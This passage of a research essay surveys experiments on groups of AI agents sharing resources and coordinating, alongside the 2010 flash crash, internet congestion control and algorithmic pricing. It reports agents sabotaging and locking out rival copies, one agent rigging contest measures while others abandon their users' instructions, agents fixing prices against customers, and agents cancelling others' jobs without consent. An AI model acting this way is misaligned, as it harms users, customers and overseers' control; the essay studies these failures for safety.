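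It is unclear whether stakes would help or hinder agreement. In *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion* (Dolan, 2026), De Marzo said the *Science Advances* set-up had "no memory, no stakes, no correct answer", and expected goals or rewards to make coordination easier. That is plausible if everyone gains from agreeing. But in *Drivers of LLM Consensus Formation Under Competing Incentives* (2026), where agents had to agree on a colour despite having different preferences, most of the open models reached agreement less often than people did.

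Agents can fail to agree even when none of them cares about the result. Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Can AI Agents Agree?*, asked groups of agents to settle on a number by exchanging messages. They often failed, and larger groups did worse. Adding a few disruptive agents lowered the success rate further. Most failures were stalls and timeouts, and only a few involved agents settling on a corrupted value. Picking one of two options from a list is evidently much easier than holding a discussion and recognising when it is over. A million AIs might drift into common habits but be unable to organise the joint response to an aggressor that the balance-of-power argument depends on.

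AI models can abandon a correct answer to conform to a group. Dolan describes a follow-up study in which models compared the lengths of lines and made similar visual judgements. They were always right when they answered alone, but began to give wrong answers when told that a group had chosen the wrong line. They conformed more when told that the group consisted of scientists or judges than when told it consisted of children or chatbots. This weakens the hope that many AIs would catch each other's mistakes. Ten AI inspectors who see each other's verdicts before deciding may provide little more protection than one, so a standing rule that they report separately would be useful.

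Many of these groups will also include people. *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026) found that mixed groups did not change steadily as the proportion of AI agents rose, so results from all-human and all-AI groups can't simply be averaged to predict how mixed groups will behave. In most of these games, matching the others was rewarded or harmless, but agents that all choose the same scarce resource get in each other's way.

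## Experiments on shared resources and conflicting goals among AI agents

When agents share a fishery or a computing budget, one agent can't use what another has taken. Many experiments on this problem build on GovSim, a simulation that Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) described in *Cooperate or Collapse*. GovSim tests whether groups of AI agents can look after a shared resource by themselves, as the villagers Ostrom studied did.

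Five agents, all copies of one language model, fish a lake that holds up to 100 tonnes of fish. Each month they choose their catches privately, see what everyone took, and then talk. The remaining fish then double, up to 100 tonnes. If the stock falls below 5 tonnes, it never recovers. The game lasts at most 12 months.

If the agents take 10 tonnes each from a full lake, the remaining 50 tonnes double to 100, and they can repeat this indefinitely. If they take 12 each, the stock falls to 80 tonnes after one month and 40 after two, and the third month's catch empties the lake. In general, a steady total catch of H tonnes a month leaves a stock of 2H unchanged. A larger stock grows until the lake is full, while a smaller one shrinks faster every month, so 2H is the edge of the full lake's basin of attraction. With a total catch of 50 tonnes, the edge is at 100, so any further loss eventually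 empties the lake. With a catch of 35, the edge is at 70, so the lake can lose almost 30 tonnes and still recover.

Piatti and colleagues tested 15 models on the lake and on two equivalent problems, a pasture and a polluted river. Most groups exhausted the resource, many in the first month. With the best model, GPT-4o, the resource lasted the full year in 53 per cent of runs, compared with 47 per cent for Claude 3 Opus and 40 per cent for GPT-4 Turbo.

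Weak reasoning was a large part of the problem. When the researchers told each agent how much everyone could take before the stock began to shrink, groups survived four months longer on average. Preventing the agents from talking increased overuse by 22 per cent. The researchers let four GPT-4o agents fish together for three months and then added a fifth that pursued only its own profit. The survival rate fell from 53 to 33 per cent, although in one run the others persuaded the newcomer to take less.

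### Better models

These results suggested that more capable models would cooperate better. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) used a similar game in which four agents share a pool of money that regrows. Five of the six models in the main results preserved the pool in every run. But one of the five was GPT-4o, which had failed in nearly half of its GovSim runs, so the change of game must explain part of the improvement. In Borah's game, the agents share whatever is left in the pool each round. An agent that takes one more unit gains 1 but loses 0.75 from its own share of the remainder, so it has little incentive to take too much.

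A harder test is to give agents goals that can't all be met. In one experiment from Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), three copies of a Claude model were each told to rewrite the same program in a different programming language. None knew about the others at first. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, ran the experiment 120 times for each model, for four hours each time. With every model, the agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage each other's work.

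Some runs ended by force, when one agent locked the others out. Others ended in passivity, when all but one agent gave up, or in a truce that all three accepted. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled, while 98 per cent of runs with Mythos 5 ended in a truce. However, agents running Mythos models often locked the others out before agreeing to a truce. Anthropic concluded that such models are not strictly better at resolving conflicts, because they can also use force more quickly.

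A truce doesn't necessarily serve the users either. Some groups of Mythos 5 agents held a contest to see which version of the program ran best. In one contest, the agent working in the language most likely to win looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour it. The losers accepted the result and abandoned their users' instructions. In many other truces, the agents asked a person to intervene, which at least left the decision with someone who could find out what the users wanted.

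Agents can also cooperate at the expense of outsiders. Anthropic had groups of three to eight agents sell goods that they all bought at the same wholesale price. When they had a private channel, the agents agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without one, they still matched each other's prices to the penny by watching the public listings. Such a market could be very stable, but customers would pay higher prices. The result also weakens Drexler's suggestion that restricting communication between AIs would prevent collusion, at least where each AI can see what the others do. The experiment doesn't show whether pricing software behaves this way in real markets.

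Better models did help groups use what their members knew. In another experiment, four agents had to choose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts they all knew favoured the worse option, while the facts favouring the better one were divided among them. Groups running Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85 per cent of the time, compared with 17 to 36 per cent for the other models. A single agent given all the facts almost always chose correctly.

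Agents can also avoid conflict by cooperating less. When Anthropic asked groups of 10 to 80 agents to build a computer game together, the older models kept proposing changes that clashed, then abandoned them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents avoided this mostly by each working in their own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents shared files extensively and still completed most of their changes. None of the groups produced a good game.

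### Laws and reserves

GovSim's agents could make promises to each other but not enforce them. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) let them make binding laws. Five agents share the lake for up to 12 rounds, and each needs 7 units of fish per round. An agent that can't meet this need from its catch and savings starves and leaves the game. Each round, agents can propose laws written as short computer programs. A law can limit catches, move resources between agents or remove a member. If it passes an automatic check and wins a majority vote, the simulation enforces it from then on.

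Rehm ran each of eight models five times in each condition. A group counted as surviving "intact" if it lasted all 12 rounds and nobody starved, even if it had voted some members out.

| Supply of fish | Most the group can take per round without shrinking the stock | Intact survival without laws | Intact survival with laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plentiful | 50 | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| Tight | falls to 32.5 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
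| Too low for five agents | falls to 28 | 0% | 2.5% |

When fish were plentiful, groups of five agents, which together needed 35 units per round, survived intact in 30 of 40 runs with laws and 21 of 40 without. Each run with laws had a matching run without them. In 12 pairs, only the group with laws survived intact, and in three, only the group without them did. If laws made no difference, chance would produce a split at least this uneven 3.5 per cent of the time (p = .035). But Rehm made six such comparisons, and correcting for this raises the figure to 21 per cent (p = .211), so the benefit is plausible but not established.

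At the lowest supply, the lake can feed exactly four agents (4 × 7 = 28), so a group of five has to remove someone, find food elsewhere or let someone starve. The agents often proposed laws to remove members, but they rarely passed them. Across all three levels of supply, 35 per cent of proposed catch limits passed, compared with 1.6 per cent of removal laws whose preview named the victim.

The form of the proposal mattered a great deal. Rehm tested several versions of one removal law. The law passed 8 per cent of the time when the preview named the agent it would remove, and 55 per cent when the removal would happen only in a later crisis. Voters had generally understood the second version, since two-thirds mentioned the removal when explaining their votes. In a separate test under the worst shortage, agents accepted their own removal 91 per cent of the time after reading a sentence about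 duty to the community, and 2.5 per cent of the time after reading one about self-interest. Laws that AIs write for themselves may therefore depend heavily on who designs the ballot.

Wording has mixed effects elsewhere too. In *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Shen, Shang and colleagues (2026) told GovSim agents whether they were on good or bad terms with each other. Groups on good terms generally managed the lake better than groups on bad terms, but not reliably better than groups told nothing. On factual questions, friendly teams were usually less accurate than teams told nothing, because agents also agreed on wrong answers.

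Rehm tried three other changes under the worst shortage, where laws alone had produced intact survival in 2.5 per cent of runs. Letting the agents reason for longer raised this to 27.5 per cent, or 11 of 40 runs. All 11 groups survived by removing members. Rehm points out that other researchers had found the opposite, with stronger reasoners cooperating less in similar dilemmas.

Giving the group a reserve of 100 units at the start also raised intact survival to 27.5 per cent, but ten of those 11 groups kept all five members. The agents could use the reserve only if they passed a law to distribute it, and only three of the eight models had groups that managed this well enough to survive. Once the supply has fallen to 28, the group is 7 units short each round, so the reserve can cover the gap for 14 rounds, longer than the whole game. The experiment therefore shows that a reserve can carry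 a group through a temporary shortage, but not what happens when the reserve runs out.

The third change let a single agent pass laws without a vote. Intact survival was 15 per cent, not significantly better than with voting, and four of the six successes came from one model. The single rulers passed about three laws per run, while the groups that reasoned for longer passed more than ten. A ruler that reasoned for longer might have done better, so the result is weak evidence about whether concentrated power itself helps.

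Scarcity also had an effect in a different kind of commons. In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) had four agents draw electricity from a shared reserve that refills at a limited rate, without being able to talk or make rules. All three model families they tested preserved the reserve when the group's needs were no greater than its maximum refill rate, but overdrew it when needs were 10 or 20 per cent greater.

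Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated that even purely self-interested users would have preserved the reserve if they had cared enough about later rounds. In the terms of the cheating game described earlier, these agents behaved as if they valued the next round too little. This failure might be easier to correct than a real conflict of interest, because the agents were damaging their own future supply.

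Spare resources helped in both simulations, but they were not enough by themselves. Without laws, nearly half of Rehm's groups failed even when there were plenty of fish.

### Copies that choose alike

Groups of identical agents can fail even when their interests don't conflict. Anthropic had agents manage jobs in a queue with limited capacity and gave them no other way to coordinate. Many of them chose the same strategy of sending requests about 30 times a second. One agent doing this would have been a nuisance, but so many doing it made the queue almost useless. In one run, the queue accepted 117 of their 2.4 million requests.

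Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, studied the problem in a setting simple enough to calculate. Nine agents each have one job left and one last chance to submit it. Service A can process six jobs and service B two. An official report still lists A as out of order, but the agents also see a record showing that it has recovered. If m agents choose A and b choose B, the number of jobs completed is

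min(m, 6) + min(b, 2).

Sending seven jobs to A and two to B completes eight jobs, while sending all nine to A completes six and leaves B idle. With four of the five models tested, all or nearly all the agents chose A. Agents running the fifth model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, spread out more but favoured B, the smaller service, and completed about five jobs.

Any one agent would have gained by switching to B. With the other eight choosing A, the ninth had a two-in-three chance of success at A and would have been certain to succeed at B. Selfish choices therefore don't explain the harm to the group. The agents all had the same information and used it in the same way, so whatever made one choose A made the others choose it too. If each had instead chosen A independently with a probability of 74 per cent, the group would have completed 7.4 jobs on average.

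The researchers then gave each agent a random number between 0 and 1, without saying what it was for. In some groups all nine agents had the same number, and in others each had a different one. The table shows the average number of jobs completed.

| Model | No number | Same number for all nine | Different numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.00 | 5.12 | 7.25 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 5.04 | 5.50 | 7.25 |
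| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.17 |

In an earlier test, agents running Sol never chose B if their number was below 0.7, but usually did if it was higher. Groups with different numbers therefore split between A and B, while most of a group sharing a high number could choose B at once. Across all groups, Sol agents chose A almost equally often in both conditions, 160 times out of 216 with shared numbers and 158 with different ones. These totals alone would not have shown that one population used its resources well and the other wasted them.

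The random number barely helped Haiku or Luna, so it doesn't work for every model. Haiku did better with an explicit rule. When the instructions assigned every possible number to one of the services, both Sol and Haiku agents followed them exactly and completed 7.46 jobs on average. A rule that covered only the low numbers and let agents with higher numbers choose freely helped Haiku but worsened Luna's results.

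Shared information can make crowding worse. In another version, 16 Luna agents could see how many requests each service had received in the previous round. All 16 went to service A, which turned away ten. Those ten all went to B, which turned away eight, and those eight all went back to A. The agents finished sooner when Ezaki and colleagues hid the numbers. However, the crowding did no harm if the agents had fewer jobs or one more round to submit them. Spare capacity can make correlated behaviour harmless, but it can also hide the problem until demand rises.

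Randomness has a drawback where agents need to act together. Suppose two identical agents each choose one of eight targets at random. They pick different targets seven times out of eight, which is good if they should split up but bad if the task needs both of them on the same target. Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Scene*, call this the symmetry trap. Trying to predict the other agent doesn't solve it, because both agents make the same prediction and respond in the same way. In a world of many AIs, agents would need to spread out over scarce resources but act together against an aggressor.

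As a remedy, Yuan and colleagues propose giving each agent a public role and having it work out, from the task and the roles, who should do what. In their own test environment, agents using this method had a success rate of 99.6 per cent, compared with 71 per cent for agents that tried to predict each other. In GovSim, the method nearly doubled the total catch. Identical reasoning then becomes an advantage because all the agents arrive at the same plan, but someone has to assign the roles first.

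Ezaki and colleagues varied what identical agents knew but not which models they ran, so their results can't show whether agents running different models would spread out on their own.

### One coordinator or an agent for each person

Each person may have their own AI agent, and those agents will interact through shared calendars, budgets and software. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared this arrangement with a single agent that acts for everyone. The table shows how close Claude Opus 5 came to the best possible result in three of the paper's four settings, and what improved the teams of agents most.

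| Shared resource | One coordinator | Separate agents that could talk | What helped the team most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64% | 30% | A team lead told to rank jobs by value |
| Queue for a software release | 92% | 81% | Knowing the priority order (97% with a team lead) |
| Clinic calendar | 84% | 71% | Stricter booking instructions (95%) |

In the fourth setting, assistants arranged meals and trips for groups in which one user had a particular request, such as eating early because of medication. The coordinator met the request about twice as often as the teams did.

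Teams failed partly because many of their members did nothing. As the group sharing the computing budget grew from four to 16 agents, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66 to 10 per cent. In the group bookings, agents also often placed the order before reading the others' messages. When Paliskara and colleagues reran failed bookings and made the agent read its messages first, 73 per cent of the Opus 5 runs succeeded, compared with 46 per cent when they changed nothing.

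Some agents raised the group's score at other users' expense. Agents running GPT and Qwen models stopped or cut back other agents' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with this interference usually scored higher than runs without it, so a group can use a resource more efficiently while some of its members lose control over their own work.

The evidence on communication is mixed. Agents sharing the computing budget did far worse when they couldn't talk, which matches what Piatti and colleagues found in the fishery. At the clinic, teams that couldn't send messages did at least as well as teams that could for four of the five models. The clinic's agents could all read shared patient notes, so they had another way to learn what the others were doing.

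Leaders didn't always help either. Adding a lead improved teams of every size that shared the computing budget, but putting one agent in charge of placing the order made almost no difference to the group bookings. Appointing a chief executive also made little difference to Anthropic's game-building groups. A leader seems to help most where nobody is setting priorities, and less where agents miss messages or lack skill.

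Borah's results seem to point the other way, because adding a powerful agent made groups much more likely to destroy their shared pool. Averaged over the six models, the pool survived in 90 per cent of runs with four equal agents and 47 per cent with a "boss" who chose last, after seeing what the others took. It survived in 23 per cent of runs with a "king" who could also take everything left, and in 13 per cent with a king who could lie about its size. GPT-5 agents preserved the pool in every run with a boss and in none with a king.

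The most likely explanation is that Borah's bosses and kings took a share for themselves, whereas the coordinators and team leads in *Worse Together* had no interests apart from those of the people they served. This is an inference, because the games also differ in other ways. It fits the older worry about control, that the benefit of a strong coordinator depends on its goals. Limits on what the leader could take also mattered. Groups with a boss, who had the same limit as everyone else, did about twice as well as groups with a king.

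### Safety as nobody's job

People are less likely to help a stranger when others are present, because each can assume that someone else will act. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) looked for it in teams of Claude agents that shared a single goal, so no failure could be due to rivalry.

In one task, the agents had to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Their instructions were to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost per patient at or below $1,000. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, and 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. Catching 95 per cent of cases means treating at least 27 people, which brings the average cost to at least $1,445, so the agents could not meet both targets and had to choose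 between them.

The researchers compared one agent working alone with a team of one manager and eight programmers, each responsible for one part of the program. With Mythos Preview, the team's program detected sepsis cases at a rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's program. Team members were less likely to test the finished program on real data, so they were less likely to notice that it missed sick patients. When they did notice, they were less likely to try to fix it. Across all five models, these three differences statistically accounted for 84 per cent of the gap between teams and single agents.

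Users often want an agent to keep to its own task, and an agent that meddled in everything would create other dangers. But in this case, nobody was responsible for the safety of the program as a whole, although every part had someone responsible for it.

Srinivasan and colleagues tried having agents review each other's work, giving the team a group chat, and telling every programmer that they were personally responsible for safety, but none of these remedies worked reliably. The most reliable remedy was to name one programmer as safety lead, with the power to change any part of the program, and to have the manager write a safety document before dividing up the work. The lead restored testing and repair, while the document apparently made each agent more cautious about its own part. The same combination did best in a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation,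 although it only partly closed the gap for one model. Diffusion of responsibility explained less of the difference on that task.

More capable models did not consistently make safer teams. Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five, had the largest gap between a team and a single agent on the sepsis task and the smallest on the news task. This counts against relying on better models alone, despite the truces Anthropic observed with Mythos 5. It also means a company can't test one team on one task and assume its other teams will be safe.

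A company can appoint a safety lead for its AI agents because it owns the whole team. Nobody has that authority over agents that belong to different people and meet by chance. Paliskara and colleagues warn that a team lead may not be available in systems that arise on their own.

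## What automated markets, networks and AI agents have done in use

Programs with different owners have interacted in markets and on networks for decades, usually with no one in charge of them all. Stability came sometimes from the participants' own behaviour, sometimes from a standing rule, and sometimes from a person who stepped in.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

At 2:32 p.m. in New York, an investment company began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The E-mini is a contract whose value follows the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. According to the official report, which Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues quote in *The Flash Crash*, the company used a program that was set to sell 9 per cent of the contracts traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. If trading rose from 10,000 contracts a minute to 50,000, the program's target for the next minute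 rose from 900 to 4,500.

The rule made sense if heavy trading meant plenty of buyers. At first, many of the buyers were high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and resell within seconds and avoid holding much. All the short-term traders together never held more than about 6,000 contracts, less than a tenth of what the company wanted to sell. Once they were near their limits, they mostly traded contracts with each other. In one 14-second period, according to the official report, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts and ended up with only about 200 more than they had at the start. This raised trading volume, so the company's program sold faster.

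By 2:45, the buy orders waiting in the E-mini market had fallen to less than 1 per cent of their morning level. With no news to explain it, the broad US market fell 5 to 6 per cent in about four and a half minutes, leaving it 9 to 10 per cent below its opening level.

At 2:45:28, the exchange's computers stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. They do this when a chain of automatic sales is about to carry the price beyond a set range. Traders could still place, change or cancel orders during the pause, and an auction then set a new starting price. The price steadied when trading resumed and soon began to rise. Shortly after 3 p.m., most prices were close to where they had been before the fall.

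Exchanges had no common pause for individual shares, and some of the most extreme share prices came after the E-mini had begun to recover. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in a paper also called *The Flash Crash*, report that shares in the consulting firm Accenture fell from $39.98 to one cent in three minutes and were back at $39.51 a minute later. The exchanges later cancelled over 20,000 trades, in more than 300 shares and funds, made at prices at least 60 per cent away from those at 2:40.

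The official report blamed the large sale, made when traders were already nervous. In 2015, US prosecutors also accused Navinder Sarao, a London trader, of contributing to the crash by placing large sell orders that he meant to cancel before anyone accepted them. Sarao later pleaded guilty to this practice, called spoofing. Aldrich and colleagues doubt that his spoofing caused the crash. They examined every order at intervals of a thousandth of a second and found that orders as far from the current price as Sarao's had almost no effect on later prices.

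In *A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets*, Menkveld and Yueshen offer another explanation. Some traders normally keep the E-mini's price in line with the prices of similar investments on other exchanges by buying whichever is cheaper. If they stopped, the seller could reach only the buyers in one market. But one of the pair wrote in the business school magazine INSEAD Knowledge that the true cause is still not understood.

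Kirilenko and colleagues found that the high-frequency traders did not change their pattern of trading when prices collapsed. They had traded the same way on the three previous days, when there was no crash. A search for a rogue program among them would have found none, and testing each program on an ordinary day would have revealed nothing wrong.

The effect of the pause is also disputed. Recovery began within seconds of it, but Aldrich and colleagues identify another possible cause. Reports of trades in a large fund that follows the S&P 500 had been reaching the market later and later. When the delay reached 90 seconds, the reporting system began to mark these trades as late, and the recovery started immediately afterwards. The marking might have brought back traders who had withdrawn because they couldn't trust the prices. The pause might also have been necessary but not sufficient. Aldrich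 and colleagues call their evidence preliminary, and a single crash isn't enough to separate the effects of two events so close together.

The recovery did not depend on the original seller stopping. According to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, the company's program kept selling into the rising market until 2:51. The recovery therefore came from market participants, probably helped by a standing rule that gave them five seconds to think. People then undid the worst trades.

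Later experience with trading pauses is mixed. US regulators introduced them for individual shares after the crash. On 24 August 2015, these pauses went off nearly 1,300 times, which made it hard for traders to work out what funds holding the paused shares were worth. In January 2016, China introduced a rule that stopped trading for 15 minutes if the market fell 5 per cent and closed it for the day at 7 per cent. On the rule's fourth day, the market hit both limits within half an hour of opening, and the regulators suspended the rule that evening. A common explanation is that traders who saw the market nearing a limit rushed to sell before trading stopped. AI agents with access to the threshold could do the same thing faster.

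### A model of AI-run portfolios

The programs of 2010 followed fairly simple rules. Many investors now ask AI models for advice, and some let AI agents trade for them, but nobody has good data on how such agents would behave together in a crash. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) therefore uses a simulation, and its results describe that model rather than any real market.

Each simulated client has an AI adviser that assesses 20 large US shares, checks the client's risk every day and trades immediately. Half of the advisers follow a rule to reduce the client's holdings when prices swing more than usual, and three in ten follow a rule to halve them after a loss of 15 per cent. Kohli based the underlying price changes on real ones from 1990 to 2022, and the advisers' trades then push prices up or down.

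Kohli measured how far the advisers' own trades pushed the market down in the worst 1 per cent of five-day periods. The fall was at least 0.62 per cent if the advisers managed 1 per cent of the market, at least 1.41 per cent if they managed 5 per cent, and at least 2.16 per cent if they managed 15 per cent. Advisers with identical opinions that reviewed each client only once a month, on staggered dates, did roughly half to two-thirds as much damage. A regulator watching ordinary price swings would have noticed almost nothing, because yearly volatility was 19.5 per cent without the advisers and 19.7 per cent when they managed 15 per cent of the market. The lake in the earlier example also looked much the same while it lost most of its resilience.

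Using AI models from more companies is a limited remedy. If the opinions of a very large group of investors have an average correlation of ρ, the group has only as much variety as 1/ρ independent investors. Kohli estimated ρ at 0.49 from figures on who uses which chatbot and how alike the models are, which makes millions of advisers equivalent to about two independent investors. With countless equally popular models, ρ would still be 0.29, and the number would rise only to 3.5. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) helps explain this, as it found that two highly capable models from different companies behaved more alike than two weaker models from the same company.

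In Kohli's simulation, more variety among models did nothing to prevent market-wide selling. Advisers' opinions mostly move money from one share to another, so advisers who agree crowd into the same shares but don't all leave the market. The risk rules make them all leave at the same time and for the same reason. The table shows how each change affected severe falls when the advisers managed 5 per cent of the market.

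| Change | Effect on severe falls |
|---|---|
| Ten equally popular model providers | No measurable change |
| Strong random noise in each adviser's opinions | 12% larger |
| Spreading each trade over five days | 24% smaller |
| A cap on the advisers' total trading on heavy days | 35% smaller |
| Different risk-rule settings for different clients | 52% smaller |
| Slower trades, the cap and different settings together | 63% smaller |

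The combination had no measurable cost for clients. On its own, the cap limited trading on about 15 per cent of days. Once Kohli had also slowed the trades and varied the settings, it did so on fewer than 1 per cent. Standing rules that stop agents from acting in unison can therefore reduce how often an emergency limit takes effect. Varying the settings had much the same effect as giving different random numbers to the identical agents that Ezaki and colleagues tested.

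Variety among models did limit the damage when one provider's model went wrong. A burst of false bad news in one model pushed the market down by 1.05 per cent when 80 per cent of the advisers used that model, and by 0.19 per cent when it was one of ten equally popular models.

In Kohli's replay of the 2020 crash, advisers controlling 10 per cent of the market made the fall 8.6 percentage points deeper, or 2.5 points deeper with the combined remedies. In a replay of the slow decline of 2008, the advisers made the low point slightly shallower, because they sold early and had begun to buy back before the decline ended. The danger therefore seems greatest when conditions change quickly, as in the model of a system that can't keep up with a moving stable state.

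The simulation's advisers follow fixed equations and are not language models. It also has no other traders who anticipate the advisers' sales. Real traders would, and they might cushion the fall or profit from deepening it. The finding that risk rules matter more than opinions has a clear mechanism and is easier to trust than any of the percentages.

### The internet's collapse and repair

In October 1986, the connection between two sites in Berkeley, California, about 400 yards apart, slowed from 32,000 bits a second to 40. It was the first of a series of collapses on the early internet. Van Jacobson investigated with Mike Karels and, in *Congestion Avoidance and Control* (1988), traced the problem to the way computers reacted to delay and published the remedy.

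Computers send data over the internet in small packets, and the receiving computer confirms each one that arrives. If no confirmation comes in time, the sender assumes the packet is lost and sends it again. On a busy network, packets wait in queues. The old software didn't allow for how much the waiting times vary, so once a network was more than about 30 per cent full, senders began to resend packets that were only late. The copies made the queues longer, which delayed more packets and produced more copies. Each computer was acting reasonably, but together they filled the network with copies of packets that had already arrived or were about to.

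Jacobson's remedy consisted of several changes to the software in each computer. A better timer stopped most of the needless copies. A connection now started with a single packet instead of a burst. Once it was running steadily, it put a new packet into the network only when an old one had left. The best-known change controls the window, the number of packets that a computer may have on their way at once:

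- When a packet is lost, cut the window to half.
- While packets keep arriving, enlarge the window by one packet per round trip (the time a packet takes to arrive and its confirmation takes to come back).

Senders have to cut their traffic by a percentage because the backlog in a congested network grows exponentially, and cuts of a fixed amount would not keep up with it. They have to increase their traffic by small amounts because a network fills up easily, and the congestion from overshooting is slow to clear.

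This rule also moves senders towards equal shares, although no sender has direct information about the others. Suppose a link has room for 24 packets, and two computers share it with windows of 20 and 4. The next increase overfills the link, both computers lose packets, and both halve their windows, to 10 and 2. Each then adds one packet per round trip until the link is full again, at 16 and 8. After the next loss and recovery the windows are 14 and 10, and then 13 and 11. The gap between the windows halves at each loss and stays the same while they grow. If both computers instead enlarged their windows by the same fixed percentage, the first window would stay five times as large as the second.

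Jacobson tested the remedy on four pairs of computers sending large files over one link at the same time. Without control of the window, the computers sent about 11,000 packets, of which 4,000 were repeats. One pair got a sixteenth of the largest share, and about a quarter of the link's capacity was wasted. With window control, only 89 of 8,281 packets were repeats, and the computers used the whole link. The shares were still unequal. Two pairs got about 8,000 bytes a second and the other two about 4,500, which Jacobson attributed to older software in two of the receiving computers.

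Under May's condition, the rule gives each sender the self-limitation it had lacked. The more a computer sends, the sooner it loses a packet and has to cut back. No central operator measures the traffic or tells anyone to slow down. The AI agents that flooded Anthropic's job queue with millions of requests had no such rule.

The rule works only if a lost packet means congestion. In 1988 this was nearly always true, because fewer than 1 per cent of packets were lost to damage on most routes. On a poor wireless link, a computer may slow down when there is no congestion. Congestion also causes packet loss only after the queue is full. Systems Approach's *How Congestion Control Saved the Internet* describes how engineers began to use rising delay as an earlier signal, starting with a design called TCP Vegas in 1994.

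Above all, the rule depends on nearly every computer following it. One that doesn't slow down gains the capacity the others give up. Jacobson accepted that software in the senders can keep the network from overloading but can't ensure fair shares, because only the gateways, where many streams of traffic meet, can detect which senders are sending too much. The gateways could discard most of the packets from a sender that took more than its share.

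Even a well-meant rule change can make connections share a link less evenly. In 2019, Ranysha Ware and colleagues studied BBR, a method from Google that relies on estimates of speed and delay and responds little to lost packets. They found that a single connection using the first version of BBR could take about 40 per cent of a link it shared with 16 connections using an older method, because those slowed down when packets were lost and the BBR connection did not.

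Cheating has stayed rare enough for the internet to keep working, partly because the rule is built into operating systems and few users have the skill or the wish to replace it. Capable AI agents might have both the skill and the wish. A rule of this kind would protect a world of AIs only if they gained nothing by breaking it, or if something like Jacobson's gateways could remove the gain.

The internet has thus stayed stable since 1988 mainly because of a standing rule, but the rule did not emerge on its own. Two people noticed the collapse, worked out the cause and wrote new software, which other engineers have revised ever since.

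### Pricing software that settles too high

The internet's stable state was the one users wanted, but prices set by software can be just as stable while leaving customers worse off.

Emilio Calvano, Giacomo Calzolari, Vincenzo Denicolò and Sergio Pastorello showed this in a simulation published in 2020. Two companies sell similar products and let software choose from 15 prices in each round. Each program keeps a table with an estimate of how much profit every possible price would eventually bring, given the prices both companies charged in the last round. At first the program often tries prices at random, and it does so less and less as time passes. After each round it revises the estimate for the price it has just charged:

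new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit this round + δ × best estimate for the next round)

Here α sets how fast the program learns, and δ = 0.95 sets how much weight it gives later profit. The programs could not send messages, and nobody had instructed them to keep prices high.

Each product cost 1 to make. If each company had charged the best price for a single round, given the other's price, each would have charged 1.47 and made a profit of 0.22. A monopolist selling both products would have charged 1.93 and made 0.34 on each. In the main experiment, the programs settled on prices that gave them about 85 per cent of the difference between the single-round profit and the monopoly profit, so each earned about 0.32. With three companies they gained 64 per cent of the difference, and with four, 56 per cent.

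Calvano and colleagues then forced one program to cut its price for a single round. The other cut its price in response, which made the first cut unprofitable, and over the next several rounds both prices returned to their old level. This is self-stabilisation in the strict sense, and it meant that customers got lower prices only briefly.

The programs typically needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn this, and few companies would let software set prices at random for that long. Some economists therefore doubted that it would happen in real shops. The best field evidence comes from German petrol stations, where Stephanie Assad, Robert Clark, Daniel Ershov and Lei Xu studied pricing software that became widely available in 2017. They didn't know which stations had bought it, so they looked for stations that suddenly began changing prices more often and reacting faster to rivals.

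Stations with no competitor nearby did not raise their profit margins after they apparently adopted the software, so it is unlikely that the software was just better at judging what drivers would pay. Where two stations competed, margins rose only if both adopted it. The increase was about 28 per cent, according to the 2020 version of the study, and began only about a year after both had adopted. The delay is consistent with the programs gradually learning not to undercut each other, but doesn't prove that they did. The whole result also depends on having correctly identified which stations had adopted the software.

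Prices can also rise without any such learning. Zach Brown and Alexander MacKay studied five online retailers of allergy drugs and found that some could change their prices much more often than others. If a slow retailer knows that a fast one will undercut any price it sets, it has little to gain from a low price, because the fast retailer will take most of the customers anyway. The slow retailer therefore charges more, and the fast one can raise its price too while staying just below. The retailers have not agreed to anything, so laws against price-fixing agreements may not apply.

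Pricing programs don't always settle on stable prices. In April 2011, the biologist Michael Eisen noticed that two sellers on Amazon were asking millions of dollars for a textbook about flies. One seller's software set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, and the other's software set its price at about 1.2706 times the first's. Each round of changes therefore multiplied both prices by about 1.268, which is a tenfold rise in about ten rounds. Neither program took account of what a buyer would pay, so the prices kept rising until somebody apparently noticed and reset the higher one, which had reached $23.7 million. If the product of the two multipliers had been below 1, the prices would have fallen towards zero, unless a seller had set a minimum.

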